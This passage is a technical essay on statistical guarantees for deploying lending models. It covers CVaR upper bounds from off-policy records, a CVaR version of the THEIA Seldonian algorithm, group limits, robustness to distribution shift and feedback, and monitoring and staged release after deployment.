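where λ is a small positive number that keeps the factor from ever becoming negative. If the CVaR really is above 15, each factor is less than 1 on average, so the bets are unfavourable and the lender shouldn't expect to get rich. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of ever multiplying the stake by 1/δ in such a game is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the lender can approve the model as soon as the stake reaches 20, whenever that happens.

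For model B with weights of 2 and 0, the best λ is about 0.0087. Each record with Y = 0 then raises the stake by 1.3 per cent, and each record with Y = 40 cuts it by a third. The stake typically reaches 20 after about 1,200 records, compared with 2,300 for Maurer and Pontil's bound at a fixed sample size. The lender doesn't know the best λ beforehand, so it would need somewhat more records. It may adjust both λ and t between records, provided that it sets them before looking at the next one, so it doesn't have to set aside separate data for choosing t.

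The bets test one threshold at one tail level. In 2022 Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues derived bands for the whole distribution function under a new decision rule, and these bands remain valid at any stopping time. A lender could calculate a CVaR bound from them in the same way as from Chandak and colleagues' band.

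## Using the bound to decide whether to deploy

An upper bound on CVaR lets the lender accept or reject a model that it already has. Usually the lender also has to choose that model from the many it could train, and the more models it compares on the same records, the more likely one is to look safe by chance. THEIA, the algorithm by Weber and colleagues, avoids this problem by using some of the records to find a model and the others to test it.

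### How THEIA searches and tests

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the records into a search set and a test set. Weber and colleagues put 60 per cent in the first and 40 per cent in the second.
2. Search for an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test, using only the search set. The result is the *candidate*.
3. For each test record, calculate ρR − τ with the candidate's weights, and use these numbers to calculate an upper bound U on g.
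4. Return the candidate if U is at most 0, and No Solution Found otherwise.

The search gives each model a score, where lower is better. It first predicts the bound the model would get in step 3, using the average and spread in the search set and the number of records in the test set, and then doubles the margin. If the predicted bound is at or below a threshold slightly under 0, the score is the model's prediction error. Otherwise, it is the largest possible error plus the predicted bound. A model that seems likely to pass therefore beats any model that doesn't, regardless of accuracy. If no model seems likely to pass, the search picks the one that comes closest.

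The doubling is needed because the model a search selects scores well partly by luck. Weber and colleagues took the factor of 2 from earlier Seldonian algorithms, where it had worked in practice. The guarantee doesn't depend on this factor, because the test doesn't use the search's prediction.

### Replacing the average with CVaR

To limit CVaR instead of the average, the lender can use the minimum formula with a fixed t. Only the two middle steps change:

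| Step | Limit on the average | Limit on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60/40 | Same |
| Search | Predict the bound on the average | Choose a t for each model and predict the bound on CVaR |
| Number for each test record | ρR − τ | Y = ρ × max(R − t, 0) |
| Upper bound U on g | Mean + margin | t + (mean of Y + margin) / α − τ |
| Decision | Return the model if U ≤ 0 | Same |

The threshold τ moves to the end of the formula so that it isn't divided by α. If the lender subtracted τ from each record, as THEIA does, that division would turn a threshold of 12 into one of 120.

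The proof of the guarantee still applies. The candidate and t are fixed once the search ends, and the test records play no part in choosing them. The upper bound on the mean of Y therefore fails with probability at most δ, whatever the search set contained. If the bound holds, U is at least g, because the minimum formula is at least the CVaR for every t. So the algorithm can return an unacceptable model only if the bound fails. Weber and colleagues' proof uses the average only to show that U is a valid bound.

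This works for any search, even a careless one, but only for one use of the test set. If the lender gets No Solution Found, changes some settings and tries again on the same test records, a bad model has another chance to pass by luck, as when a developer tests 20 prompts. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which compares new policies with a baseline by their averages, makes the same correction by giving each of L tests a failure probability of δ/L.

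THEIA's other guarantee, that it will eventually find an acceptable model if one exists, doesn't carry over as easily. The proof requires U to approach g as records accumulate. With a fixed t, U approaches a higher value unless t is the new model's VaR. A lender that re-estimates t from a growing search set should get the same guarantee, but this would need its own proof.

The lender may also want to set τ to the old model's CVaR, which it knows only approximately. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) addresses this problem for average rewards, such as those from search rankings. Its algorithm deploys a new policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's reward reaches the upper bound on the old policy's reward. Either bound can fail, so the failure probability is at most 2δ. For CVaR, the lender would deploy the new model only if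 the upper bound on its CVaR were no higher than a lower bound on the old model's CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller's method can compute that lower bound from the old records.

### Why Student's t is doubtful for the tail

Weber and colleagues used a t-test, and *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass tutorial, uses the same one. The test assumes that the average of the numbers is normally distributed, which is often close enough to true for an average repercussion to which many applicants contribute. But for CVaR, every applicant who loses no more than t contributes a 0. Under model B with weights of 2 and 0, Y is 40 for 2.5 per cent of records and 0 for the rest, so about 25 records in a test set of 1,000 determine the result.

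A sample that happens to contain too few losses has a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the t-test's margin shrinks when it should grow. With δ = 0.05, the t-test's upper bound on model B's CVaR is below the true value of 10 in about 9 per cent of samples of 1,000 records and 12 per cent of samples of 200. The t-test does far worse if losses are rarer and larger. In the example where the bootstrap gives an upper bound of 0 for 37 per cent of samples, the t-test does too.

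The search can make this worse because it looks for models with low predicted bounds, including models whose harms are missing from the records. One example is the model that often chooses a harmful label to which the old model gave a probability of 0.0001. The test records are new, but they will probably lack the same cases.

Maurer and Pontil's bound guards against this because its margin includes the largest possible weight, which is 5,000 for that model. The margin would exceed any threshold the lender might set. The lender has to derive the largest possible weight from the two models, for instance from a minimum probability built into the old one, because the test set might not contain it.

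### An acceptable model refused

Suppose the lender sets τ = 12, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the candidate is model B, with weights of 2 and 0. Its true CVaR is 10, so it is acceptable. With t = 0, the true mean of Y is 1, and the model passes if the upper bound on that mean is at most 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

If the lender has 5,000 records, 2,000 of them are in the test set, and about 50 of those show a loss with a positive weight. With exactly 50 such losses, the mean of Y is 1 and Maurer and Pontil's margin is 0.55, so the upper bound on the CVaR is 15.5 and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The model would pass only if the test set contained 35 such losses or fewer, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time.

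| Total records | Test records | Bound with the expected number of losses | Chance that model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 15.5 | under 2% |
| 12,500 | 5,000 | 13.1 | 13% |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 12.04 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 11.4 | 91% |

A lender that collects only enough records for the expected bound to fall to 12 has an even chance of approving the model, because about half of all samples contain more losses than expected. It needs nearly twice as many records for a 90 per cent chance. A threshold closer to the true CVaR requires more records. With τ = 11, the expected bound meets the threshold at about 35,000 test records instead of 10,000.

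THEIA's doubled margin makes the search stricter than the test. Even with 50,000 records, the predicted bound for model B would be about 12.7, so the search would rank any model predicted to pass above model B, however inaccurate that model was. A factor smaller than two would let the search propose model B more often without weakening the guarantee.

No Solution Found therefore doesn't mean that the candidate is harmful. The lender can learn more from the estimate behind the bound. An estimate of 10 with a bound of 15.5 suggests waiting for more records, while an estimate of 18 suggests training a different model. The lender can't raise τ to 16 after seeing the result. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before companies deploy them, requires the company to set the loss function, tail level, limit and confidence level before it looks at the test results. If the sample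 is too small, the result is "insufficient evidence" and the limit stays the same.

Refusing to deploy a model never counts as a mistake under the formal guarantee, but it can also cause harm. If the old model's CVaR is 18, applicants continue to bear those losses while the lender collects the records it needs to approve model B.

Delays were shorter in experiments that put limits on averages. In an early test on simulated insulin dosing with δ = 0.05, Thomas and colleagues found that their algorithm began to return solutions frequently after roughly 100 to 150 days of data. This was slightly later than when the conventional algorithm began to act safely, and they attribute the delay to the guarantee. In *Seldonian Toolkit*, a paper on a software library for such algorithms, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues required house-price predictions to be similarly accurate in two postal areas. The algorithm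 returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points.

### Separate limits for groups

A limit on the CVaR of all applicants can miss severe harm to a small group. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group in which everyone loses 20 units, and nobody else loses anything, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20 × 20 / 100 = 4. The model meets a limit of 12, although it does the greatest possible harm to every member of the group.

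THEIA allows a separate constraint for each group and returns a model only if it passes every test. With CVaR, each test concerns the worst tenth of one group and can use only that group's records. If model B's effects were the same in a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the lender would need 20,000 test records from that group for a 91 per cent chance of approval. That requires 400,000 test records across all applicants, or a million records including those not used for testing. Few lenders have that many, so for a small group they may have to constrain the average over the whole group or its worst half instead of its worst tenth.

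The lender doesn't have to divide δ among the groups. To be deployed, a candidate that is unacceptable for some group must pass that group's test, which happens with probability at most δ however many other tests there are. The lender would have to divide δ if it wanted to publish a bound for every group and claim that all of them hold. But an acceptable model must also pass every test. If there are ten groups of the same size and each test has an independent 91 per cent chance of success, the model passes all ten only 39 per cent of the time.

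(In the pseudocode for several constraints, the loop that calculates the bounds runs over all n records. This must be a slip, since the proof refers to the test set alone.)

Weber and colleagues point out that if a group has too few records, THEIA returns no model rather than one that favours the groups with more data. This protects the small group from an untested change, but a lack of records about a few people can also block a change that would help everyone, including them.

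The population's CVaR at a low tail level limits the average loss of groups that the lender hasn't identified, and at a still lower level it also limits their CVaR. The worst tenth of a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants is 0.5 per cent of all applicants, so its average loss can't exceed the population's CVaR at α = 0.005. This is a strict standard, since Model B's CVaR at that level is 20 no matter how evenly its losses are spread over the groups.

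### Staying close to the old model

The search in THEIA favours candidates that resemble the old model because large weights widen the margin, though THEIA does not explicitly require this resemblance. This preference guards against unreliable estimates, but it also limits the improvements the lender can make.

In the example, the old model made the candidate's prediction half the time. If it had done so only 5 per cent of the time, the weight would be 20 instead of 2, and the lender would need about 105,000 test records instead of 10,000 for the expected bound to reach 12. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault, 2026) proves a similar result for VaR. On a class of problems where the old policy rarely takes some actions, the number of records needed grows in proportion to a measure of how poorly the old policy covers the new one. It also grows with the inverse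 square of the safety margin, but only logarithmically with the number of policies searched.

The lender's past decisions therefore determine which changes it can justify. If its old model refused nearly everyone with a certain kind of job, the records contain little evidence that approving such applicants would be safe. The search will tend to yield a model that keeps refusing them, whether or not the refusals were sensible.

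One compromise is to mix the two models. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that tests mixtures in which the old model makes 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the decisions. In a half-and-half mixture, a weight of 20 falls to 10.5, which roughly halves the number of records needed for the same margin. But the mixture also makes only about half the improvement. If τ is the old model's CVaR, the lender has to detect a difference half as large, which takes four times as many records. Mixing is more useful when the old model is already well within the limit.

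Another option is to depart from the old model only where there is enough data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps the old policy's probability for any action with too few records in a given situation. Unusual applicants would still get the old model's decisions and suffer any harm those decisions cause.

### THEIA's experiments

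Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on two sets of real data. The first came from a national archive on young people in US foster care, and the models used five attributes, including race, to predict whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. The second contained financial information on 250,000 loan applicants, and the models predicted whether an applicant would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. A new model had to leave each of two racial groups in the first experiment, and each of two age groups in the second, no worse off on average than the old model did. The researchers set δ = 0.1 for each constraint and ran 500 trials.

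The features and labels were real, but a formula generated the repercussions. In the foster-care experiment it was

R = −( w × Ŷ + (1 − w) × noise )

where Ŷ is 1 if the model predicts a job, w sets how much predictions matter, and the noise has a different mean and spread for each racial group. The idea is that a person whom the model expects to find a job is more likely to receive financial aid. The loan experiment used a non-linear relationship and also simulated a change in conditions after the data were collected.

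THEIA didn't have access to the formula, so this was a fair test of whether it can work from records alone. But the formula makes the foster-care constraint simple. Because the noise has the same average under both models, the new model meets the constraint exactly when it predicts a job at least as often as the old model in each group.

Every model that THEIA returned satisfied both constraints in both experiments. The researchers compared it with logistic regression, two fairness methods (Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints) and older quasi-Seldonian algorithms that enforced five standard definitions of fairness. These methods either always violated both constraints, or violated one and satisfied the other only some of the time. This supports the claim that ordinary fairness checks don't control later effects, but none of them tried to limit repercussions, so the results don't show how THEIA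 compares with other ways of using the same information. A version of THEIA without the final test would have been a useful comparison.

The failure rate was zero, where 10 per cent was permissible, but this is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the t-test, because the search avoids models near the limit and a refusal counts as a success. Checking the t-test would require applying it to models just over the limit and counting how many pass.

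| | Foster care (w = 0.9) | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Violations by THEIA's models | None | None |
| Share of the data at which it began to return models | 3.1% (1.5% according to a footnote) | 0.1%, or about 250 clients |
| Share at which it did so consistently | 12.5% (90% of trials) | 0.4%, or about 1,000 clients (all trials) |
| Accuracy | About 90% with few records, slightly below the other methods, then equal to them | Equal to or above the other methods |

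In the foster-care experiment, the researchers also required an accuracy of at least 75 per cent, and they varied w from 0 to 1. When w was small, the effect of a prediction was hard to distinguish from noise, so THEIA returned models less often, and the accuracy of the returned models fell from 95 to 90 per cent. At w = 0, predictions have no effect, so every model is exactly as good as the old one and the true g is 0. A valid upper bound then can't reliably fall below 0, even with more data.

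The small amounts of data in the table apply to limits on averages. A CVaR limit would also have measured something different, because at w = 0.9 the worst-off tenth of each group consists entirely of people for whom the model predicted no job, if there are enough of them. A model's CVaR at α = 0.1 would therefore have changed very little until the model predicted a job for more than nine-tenths of a group.

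### Experiments with limits on CVaR

No published experiment seems to test the CVaR version of THEIA with a finite-sample guarantee and records from only an old model, though several projects come close.

The Seldonian Toolkit, the library that Hoag and colleagues describe, has a component for CVaR constraints. According to the documentation page *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode*, the component uses Thomas and Learned-Miller's inequalities to bound the CVaR of a model's squared prediction error at α = 0.1. One function computes the predicted bound in the search, and another computes the bound in the test. A lender could use the component to limit its model's worst prediction errors, but not the model's repercussions, because the component doesn't reweight old outcomes.

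Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, limit the CVaR of costs under a new policy using data from earlier policies. They tested their algorithm on simulated and real robots, where it had the fewest constraint violations of the methods compared. Like THEIA's search, it keeps each new policy close to the data, here by explicitly limiting how far the policy may move.

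The bound assumes that total costs are normally distributed, so it calculates the CVaR at α = 0.1 as the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. For model B, this gives 8.65, but the true CVaR is 10. At α = 0.05 it gives 10, but the true CVaR is 20. The algorithm also learns by running each new policy, so it may break the limit while learning, which a lender wants to avoid.

Work on language models has so far offered either a Seldonian guarantee or control of the tail, but not both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains language models with the Seldonian split, search and test, but limits only the expected cost of their answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, which controls a family of measures that includes CVaR. In its experiments, this made answers more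 harmless than limiting the expected cost did. However, the comparison is part of the training objective, so a developer would still need a separate test on new data to get a Seldonian guarantee.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* presents a method for learning a policy from old records. It proves that, with enough records, the learned policy has nearly the best possible value of a chosen risk measure, such as CVaR. But even the best available policy may have a risk above the lender's limit.

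*READY or Not* uses the right kind of test, based on an upper bound on CVaR calculated from data that the developer didn't use to choose the policy. But it calculates the bound with the bootstrap, which can miss rare losses.

Bourigault's method, Tail-Cert, has a finite-sample guarantee and uses only old records, but it bounds VaR rather than CVaR. It returns either an upper bound for the chosen policy or "inconclusive". Unlike THEIA, it doesn't split the data. Its bounds hold for all the candidate policies at once, so it can choose and test a policy on the same records. In simulations, reusing the records without this precaution led to false approvals, while splitting them made it harder to approve good policies. A lender with few records might therefore do better with a CVaR version of Tail-Cert than with a CVaR version of THEIA.

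## When conditions change after the data were collected

Every bound so far applies to applicants and conditions like those when the lender collected its records. But the lender waits two years for outcomes and may then use its new model for several more. In that time unemployment can rise, or applicants can learn which answers on the form get them a loan.

### A small change in a small tail

Suppose the share of applicants who lose 20 units under model B rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The mean rises from 1 to 1.4 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 10 to 14. Both increase by 40 per cent, but the CVaR rises ten times as much in units because it averages the extra losses over a tenth of applicants instead of all of them. Both measures have a maximum of 20, which the CVaR reaches once a tenth of applicants lose 20 units and the mean reaches only once all of them do.

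Chandak and colleagues give a correction for abrupt changes. They assume that the change moves the new model's distribution function by at most ε at any point. The lender then widens its confidence band by ε on each side, keeping both curves between 0 and 1. Whenever the original band encloses the earlier distribution function, the wider band encloses the later one, so the failure probability is still at most δ.

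In the earlier example with three key points, setting ε = 0.02 raises the upper limit on the share of applicants who lose more than 10 points from 0.0786 to 0.0986. The bound on the CVaR rises from 25.7 to 29.7, which is barely below the 30 points that the lender already knew was the most anyone could lose.

The next table gives the highest values that model B's mean and CVaR could reach if no loss could exceed 20 units and the lender knew the old distribution exactly, so it leaves out sampling error.

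| Largest change ε | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 15 | 20 |

Once ε reaches α, the bound equals the known maximum for every model, because the change could fill the whole tail with the worst possible loss. For model B, the bound reaches the maximum when ε is half of α, since people who lose 20 units already make up half of the tail. Collecting more records can't lower this bound, so a lender with τ = 12 could never approve model B if it had to allow for an ε above 0.01.

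The lender has to choose ε from its knowledge of the field because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, past data may contain no information about an abrupt and arbitrary change. The lender can think of ε as a share of applicants. If new people replace 2 per cent of applicants and nothing changes for the rest, the distribution function moves by at most 0.02, whatever the new people lose. The lender can also measure how far the function moved between past years, but this only shows how far it moves in ordinary years.

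Counting people in this way ignores how much each person's loss changes. Under model A everyone loses 1 unit. If a slight downturn raises that to 1.01, the distribution function between those two values falls from 1 to 0, so ε would have to be 1 and the bound would be useless, even though the CVaR has risen by only 0.01. For a change that affects everybody a little, the lender would do better to add a margin to the losses.

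### The same condition in planning

Pariente and Indelman use the same kind of condition for a different purpose. They study agents, such as robots, that choose actions by simulating what might follow. An accurate simulation takes a lot of computing, so the agent runs a cheaper one and has to know how wrong its CVaR could be. If the cheap model's distribution function is nowhere more than ε above the accurate one's, ε is smaller than α and no cost exceeds b, then

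CVaR at α (accurate) ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × CVaR at α − ε (cheap)

For model B with ε = 0.02, this gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 14, as in the table. If losses could reach 100 units, it would give 30. As with sampling error, the upper bound needs a limit in only one direction. With a limit in the other direction too, the lower bound is 6, the CVaR if the share of losers fell to 3 per cent.

A second theorem adds the sampling error from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to ε. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and 1,000 direct observations of model B, the sum is 0.0587 and the bound is 20. With 10,000 observations the bound is 16.4, and it stays above 14 however many observations there are.

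Pariente and Indelman also derive a bound that lets the permitted difference vary with the size of the loss, but they leave the choice of such limits to future work. This bound could help a lender that expects many small losses to shift but has reason to think the share of severe losses will rise by at most half a percentage point. Under that limit, model B's CVaR could be no higher than 11.

The planner can calculate ε because it has both models. Pariente and Indelman add up the expected differences between the two models' predictions at each step of the plan. At half a percentage point per step, the total reaches 0.12 after 24 steps, which is more than an α of 0.1. A lender has no model of next year's applicants to compare with last year's, so it has to assume a value for ε.

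### Gradual change

If conditions change slowly, the records contain evidence of the change. Suppose the reweighted share of applicants who lose 20 units was 3 per cent among those who applied in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third. Pooling the three years gives 4 per cent and a CVaR of 8 at α = 0.1. But the outcomes for third-year applicants arrive two years later, so the new model's first applicants apply in year five. If the trend continues, 7 per cent of them will lose 20 units, and the CVaR will be 14.

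Chandak and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

1. For each key point κ, calculate ρ × 1(R > κ) for every record. Each of these numbers is an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the share of people above κ at the time of that record.
2. Fit a curve to the numbers by least squares, using a chosen family of curves such as sums of sine waves.
3. Extend the curve to the date of deployment.
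4. Estimate the error of the forecast with the *wild bootstrap*, and join the resulting intervals into a band as before.

In its simplest form, the wild bootstrap flips the sign of each record's distance from the fitted curve at random, adds the result back to the curve and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast varies. Each record's error keeps its size, which matters here because records with large weights scatter far more than the rest.

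The resulting intervals are approximate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. A lender that uses them gives up the finite-sample guarantee and has to assume that one curve from the chosen family describes both the past and the future. A goodness-of-fit test can show that a curve describes the past badly, but no test on old records can detect a future recession.

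Extrapolation is also less precise than averaging. With 1,000 outcomes a year from the new model itself, the example's year-five CVaR forecast of 14 would have a typical error of about 2.7 units, nearly four times that of the three-year average.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system with five items, in which users' interest in each item drifted at different speeds. The old policy picked items uniformly at random for 1,000 episodes, and the new policy was close to the best one for the next episode. When interests didn't drift, the ordinary band and the trend-based band both roughly contained the true distribution function, and the ordinary band was tighter. When interests drifted, the ordinary band failed, and it was badly wrong when they drifted fast. The trend-based band was more accurate throughout and widened as the fluctuations grew.

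The forecast in this test was for only one episode beyond the 1,000 recorded, whereas the lender in the example must forecast two years ahead from a three-year record. The comparison was also of the whole distribution function, not the CVaR.

### A different mix of applicants

Some changes need no correction. The reweighted form shows that the CVaR already limits the average loss of any group that makes up a share α or more of the old population. Suppose the lender closes all its branches except those in one region, which supplied a tenth of its applicants. If people there fare as they did before, their average loss under model B can't exceed 10 units, and the lender can conclude this without assuming a value for ε.

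This limits only the new population's average. To limit its CVaR at α, the lender has to use the old CVaR at a level below α. If no kind of applicant becomes more than k times as common, the new CVaR at α can't exceed the old CVaR at α/k. For model B with α = 0.1 and k = 1.4, the limit is the old CVaR at 0.0714, which is 14. With k = 2, the limit is 20.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) evaluates medical prediction models on worst-case groups of this kind. The user states how large the group must be, which variables may change and which must keep their distribution. For example, doctors at another hospital may order a blood test more or less often for similar patients. To represent this, the user holds the distribution of patients' characteristics fixed and lets the frequency of the test vary. Among the groups that meet the user's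 conditions, the method looks for the one with the highest average loss.

Unless the search is limited to the shift of interest, the worst group it finds can reflect some other change. Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the worst 60 per cent of cases for a real diagnostic model. When all the features could shift, the worst group had a very different age distribution from the full sample, but the age distribution stayed the same when only the ordering of tests could shift.

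Their formula is the minimum formula for CVaR with two alterations. It has a separate t for each value of the fixed variables, and it replaces each person's loss with the average loss of people who have the same recorded variables. The second alteration can make a large difference. If an applicant's features don't indicate whether model B will harm her, everyone's average loss is 1, so the worst tenth by this measure also loses 1 on average, although the CVaR is 10. The lower figure is correct if only the mix of recorded features changes. If the new applicants also differ in ways that the lender doesn't record, only the CVaR of the individual losses is high enough to cover the change. (Their losses are prediction errors, and their confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many records, so a lender would have to adapt both.)

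A lender that can predict the new mix of applicants need not prepare for the worst one. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants are under 30, and that 13 per cent of them lose 20 units under model B, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. If the under-30s' share grows to 40 per cent, then 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7 per cent of all applicants will lose 20 units, and the CVaR will be 14. If the lender knows only that the share will be between 30 and 40 per cent, the CVaR will be between 12 and 14, and the lender should plan for 14 rather than the general limit of 20 for k = 2.

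In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) builds knowledge of the population after deployment into Seldonian algorithms. The user supplies each group's share of that population, either exactly or as an interval, and the algorithm computes its upper bound for that population. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) notes that the approach works with any procedure for training the model.

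In the experiments, the algorithms had to avoid discriminating between students by sex while the racial mix of the students changed. Giguere used five definitions of fairness. For each one, the new algorithms kept their guarantee after the change and standard Seldonian algorithms did not. In the test based on disparate impact, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, the new algorithms were less accurate and needed more data. For demographic parity, a related definition, the approximate version of the new algorithm needed about as much data as the standard ones. A second set of algorithms covers changes that can't be described in terms of group shares. Their guarantees also held, even when the changes were deliberately harmful.

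All these constraints concern rates and averages. Giguere suggests bounds designed for CVaR as an extension. A lender could build this extension by multiplying each record's weight by its group's new share divided by the old one. This ratio is 2 for the under-30s and 0.75 for the others. The bounds in the earlier sections would then apply, but the maximum weight would double from 2 to 4, so the lender would need more records.

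### People who adapt to the model

Deploying a model can change the population it is used on. If applicants learn that the new model favours people with few open loans, some will close accounts they don't use. Their files will then look like those of the cautious borrowers in the old records, but they may not repay as those borrowers did. Machine-learning researchers call this feedback *performativity*. It is harder to handle than a shift with an outside cause because its size depends on which model the lender chooses.

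Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with it by releasing a model in stages. In their credit example, the lender approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cut-off. It starts with a cut-off so strict that it makes no losses, and relaxes it in rounds, collecting new data each time. In simplified form, a lender that approved a share x₀ of applicants in the last round may approve a share x in the next one if

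estimated loss at x + sampling margin + γ × (x − x₀) ≤ limit

The third term accounts for people's reactions. γ must be larger than the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can shift as the lender becomes more lenient. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss stays within the limit in every round, not just the last.

Suppose the average loss per applicant is 2x units, where x is the share of applicants approved, the limit is 1.5, the sampling margin is 0.1 and γ is 4. Without the third term, the lender would approve 70 per cent of applicants in the first round. With it, the lender may approve 23 per cent in the first round, 39 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third. The share approaches 70 per cent only gradually, even if nobody reacts. If each round takes two years, the lender needs six years of outcomes before it can exceed 49 per cent.

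Like ε, γ is unknown. Li and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the problem to estimate its range, then choosing a value that is high enough. They measure how far the distribution moves by *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest version is the smallest average change in losses that turns one distribution into the other. This distance depends on the size of each change, so a rise of 0.01 in everyone's loss counts as 0.01. But a distance of w can move the CVaR by up to w/α, so at α = 0.1 the allowance for reactions may have to be ten times as large for the CVaR as for the mean.

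The method also requires a safe starting point. In this example, the losses at issue are the lender's own, so refusing everybody is safe. But refusal can harm applicants who would have used the money well, so a lender that limits repercussions would have to start from its old model, and could do so only if that model is already within the limit.

### When one person's outcome depends on another's prediction

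Reweighting assumes that an applicant's outcome isn't affected by the predictions made for other applicants. This fails if applicants affect one another, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose the old model approved half the mortgage applicants in a town, and they did well. The new model would approve 90 per cent, house prices would rise, and every borrower would end up with a larger debt. Reweighting would count each approved applicant in the old records 1.8 times, but none of them bought in a town where nearly everyone could borrow.

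The lender could in principle treat the whole town as one record and multiply its applicants' weights together, but even with only 24 applicants, the resulting weights would vary as much as they do for 24 monthly decisions about one customer. It would be more practical to introduce the new model in some randomly chosen towns, keep the old one in others, and compare towns instead of individuals.

Records also contain less information when their outcomes are linked. Chandak and colleagues' guarantee requires independent records. If 1,000 applicants come from 50 towns and everyone in a town gains or loses together, the lender effectively has closer to 50 independent records than 1,000.

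### Severe events that the records don't contain

A harm may be missing from the records because it is rare. The bounds allow for this as long as conditions stay the same. If none of 1,000 people served by a model suffered a particular loss, the lender can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the loss affects at most 0.3 per cent of people. At α = 0.1, such a loss adds at most 0.6 to the CVaR if it is 20 units, but up to 30 if it is 1,000 units.

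This calculation only reweights recorded events, so it doesn't cover a harm that could not have happened when the lender collected its data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model for an intensive care unit. Records from an emergency department can't show how the model will perform, because some events occur only in intensive care.

A recession poses a similar problem for the lender. A hundred thousand records from three good years contain a lot of information about applicants but almost none about recessions. If 15 per cent of applicants would lose 20 units in a recession, model B's CVaR would then be 20, and any bound calculated from the good years would have been too low unless it was already at the maximum. To address this problem, the Basel rules require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a past period of severe financial stress. A lender could do the same with records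 from an earlier recession, or it could assume a share of severe losses and calculate the resulting CVaR. The result describes a scenario and has no confidence level, but it shows how bad a recession would have to be for the CVaR to exceed the limit.

### Monitoring and staged release

Once the new model is in use, the lender collects outcomes that need no weights and reflect current conditions. It can use them to test the model with the same kind of bet it could use to approve a model early. Suppose it approved model B with τ = 12, α = 0.1 and t = 0, on the condition that the average loss is at most 1.2. It now bets against that condition, multiplying its stake after each outcome by 1 + λ × (R − 1.2), and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. As long as the condition holds, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most 5 per cent.

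If 10 per cent of applicants lose 20 units from the start, the CVaR is 20 and the alarm typically comes after about 250 outcomes with the best choice of λ. If only 7 per cent do, the CVaR is 14 and the alarm takes about 3,500 outcomes. Losses that begin later take longer to detect, because the stake shrinks before they start. The lender can start a new bet at intervals, but it then has to divide δ among the bets.

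The delay before outcomes are known is the larger problem. A lender that serves 5,000 applicants a year will have made 10,000 decisions with the new model before it sees its first two-year savings rate. It can track missed payments in the first months and the mix of features in new applications sooner. From a change in the mix, the lender can learn that different people are applying, but not whether people with the same features now fare worse after the same prediction.

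Using the model for only a tenth of applicants at first would expose 1,000 people instead of 10,000 in those two years. If the lender chooses that tenth at random, the other applicants also serve as a comparison group. A rise in severe losses in both groups suggests that the economy has changed, while a rise only among those judged by the new model suggests that the model is the cause.

But a small release can miss effects that depend on scale. House prices may not change until the lender approves most of a town, and applicants have little reason to adapt to a model that is used on only one in ten of them. Li and colleagues' procedure therefore limits the size of each step and collects new data before the next. If a model passes its test at 10 per cent and the lender then switches everyone to it at once, the lender is relying on evidence from a population that hadn't yet reacted.
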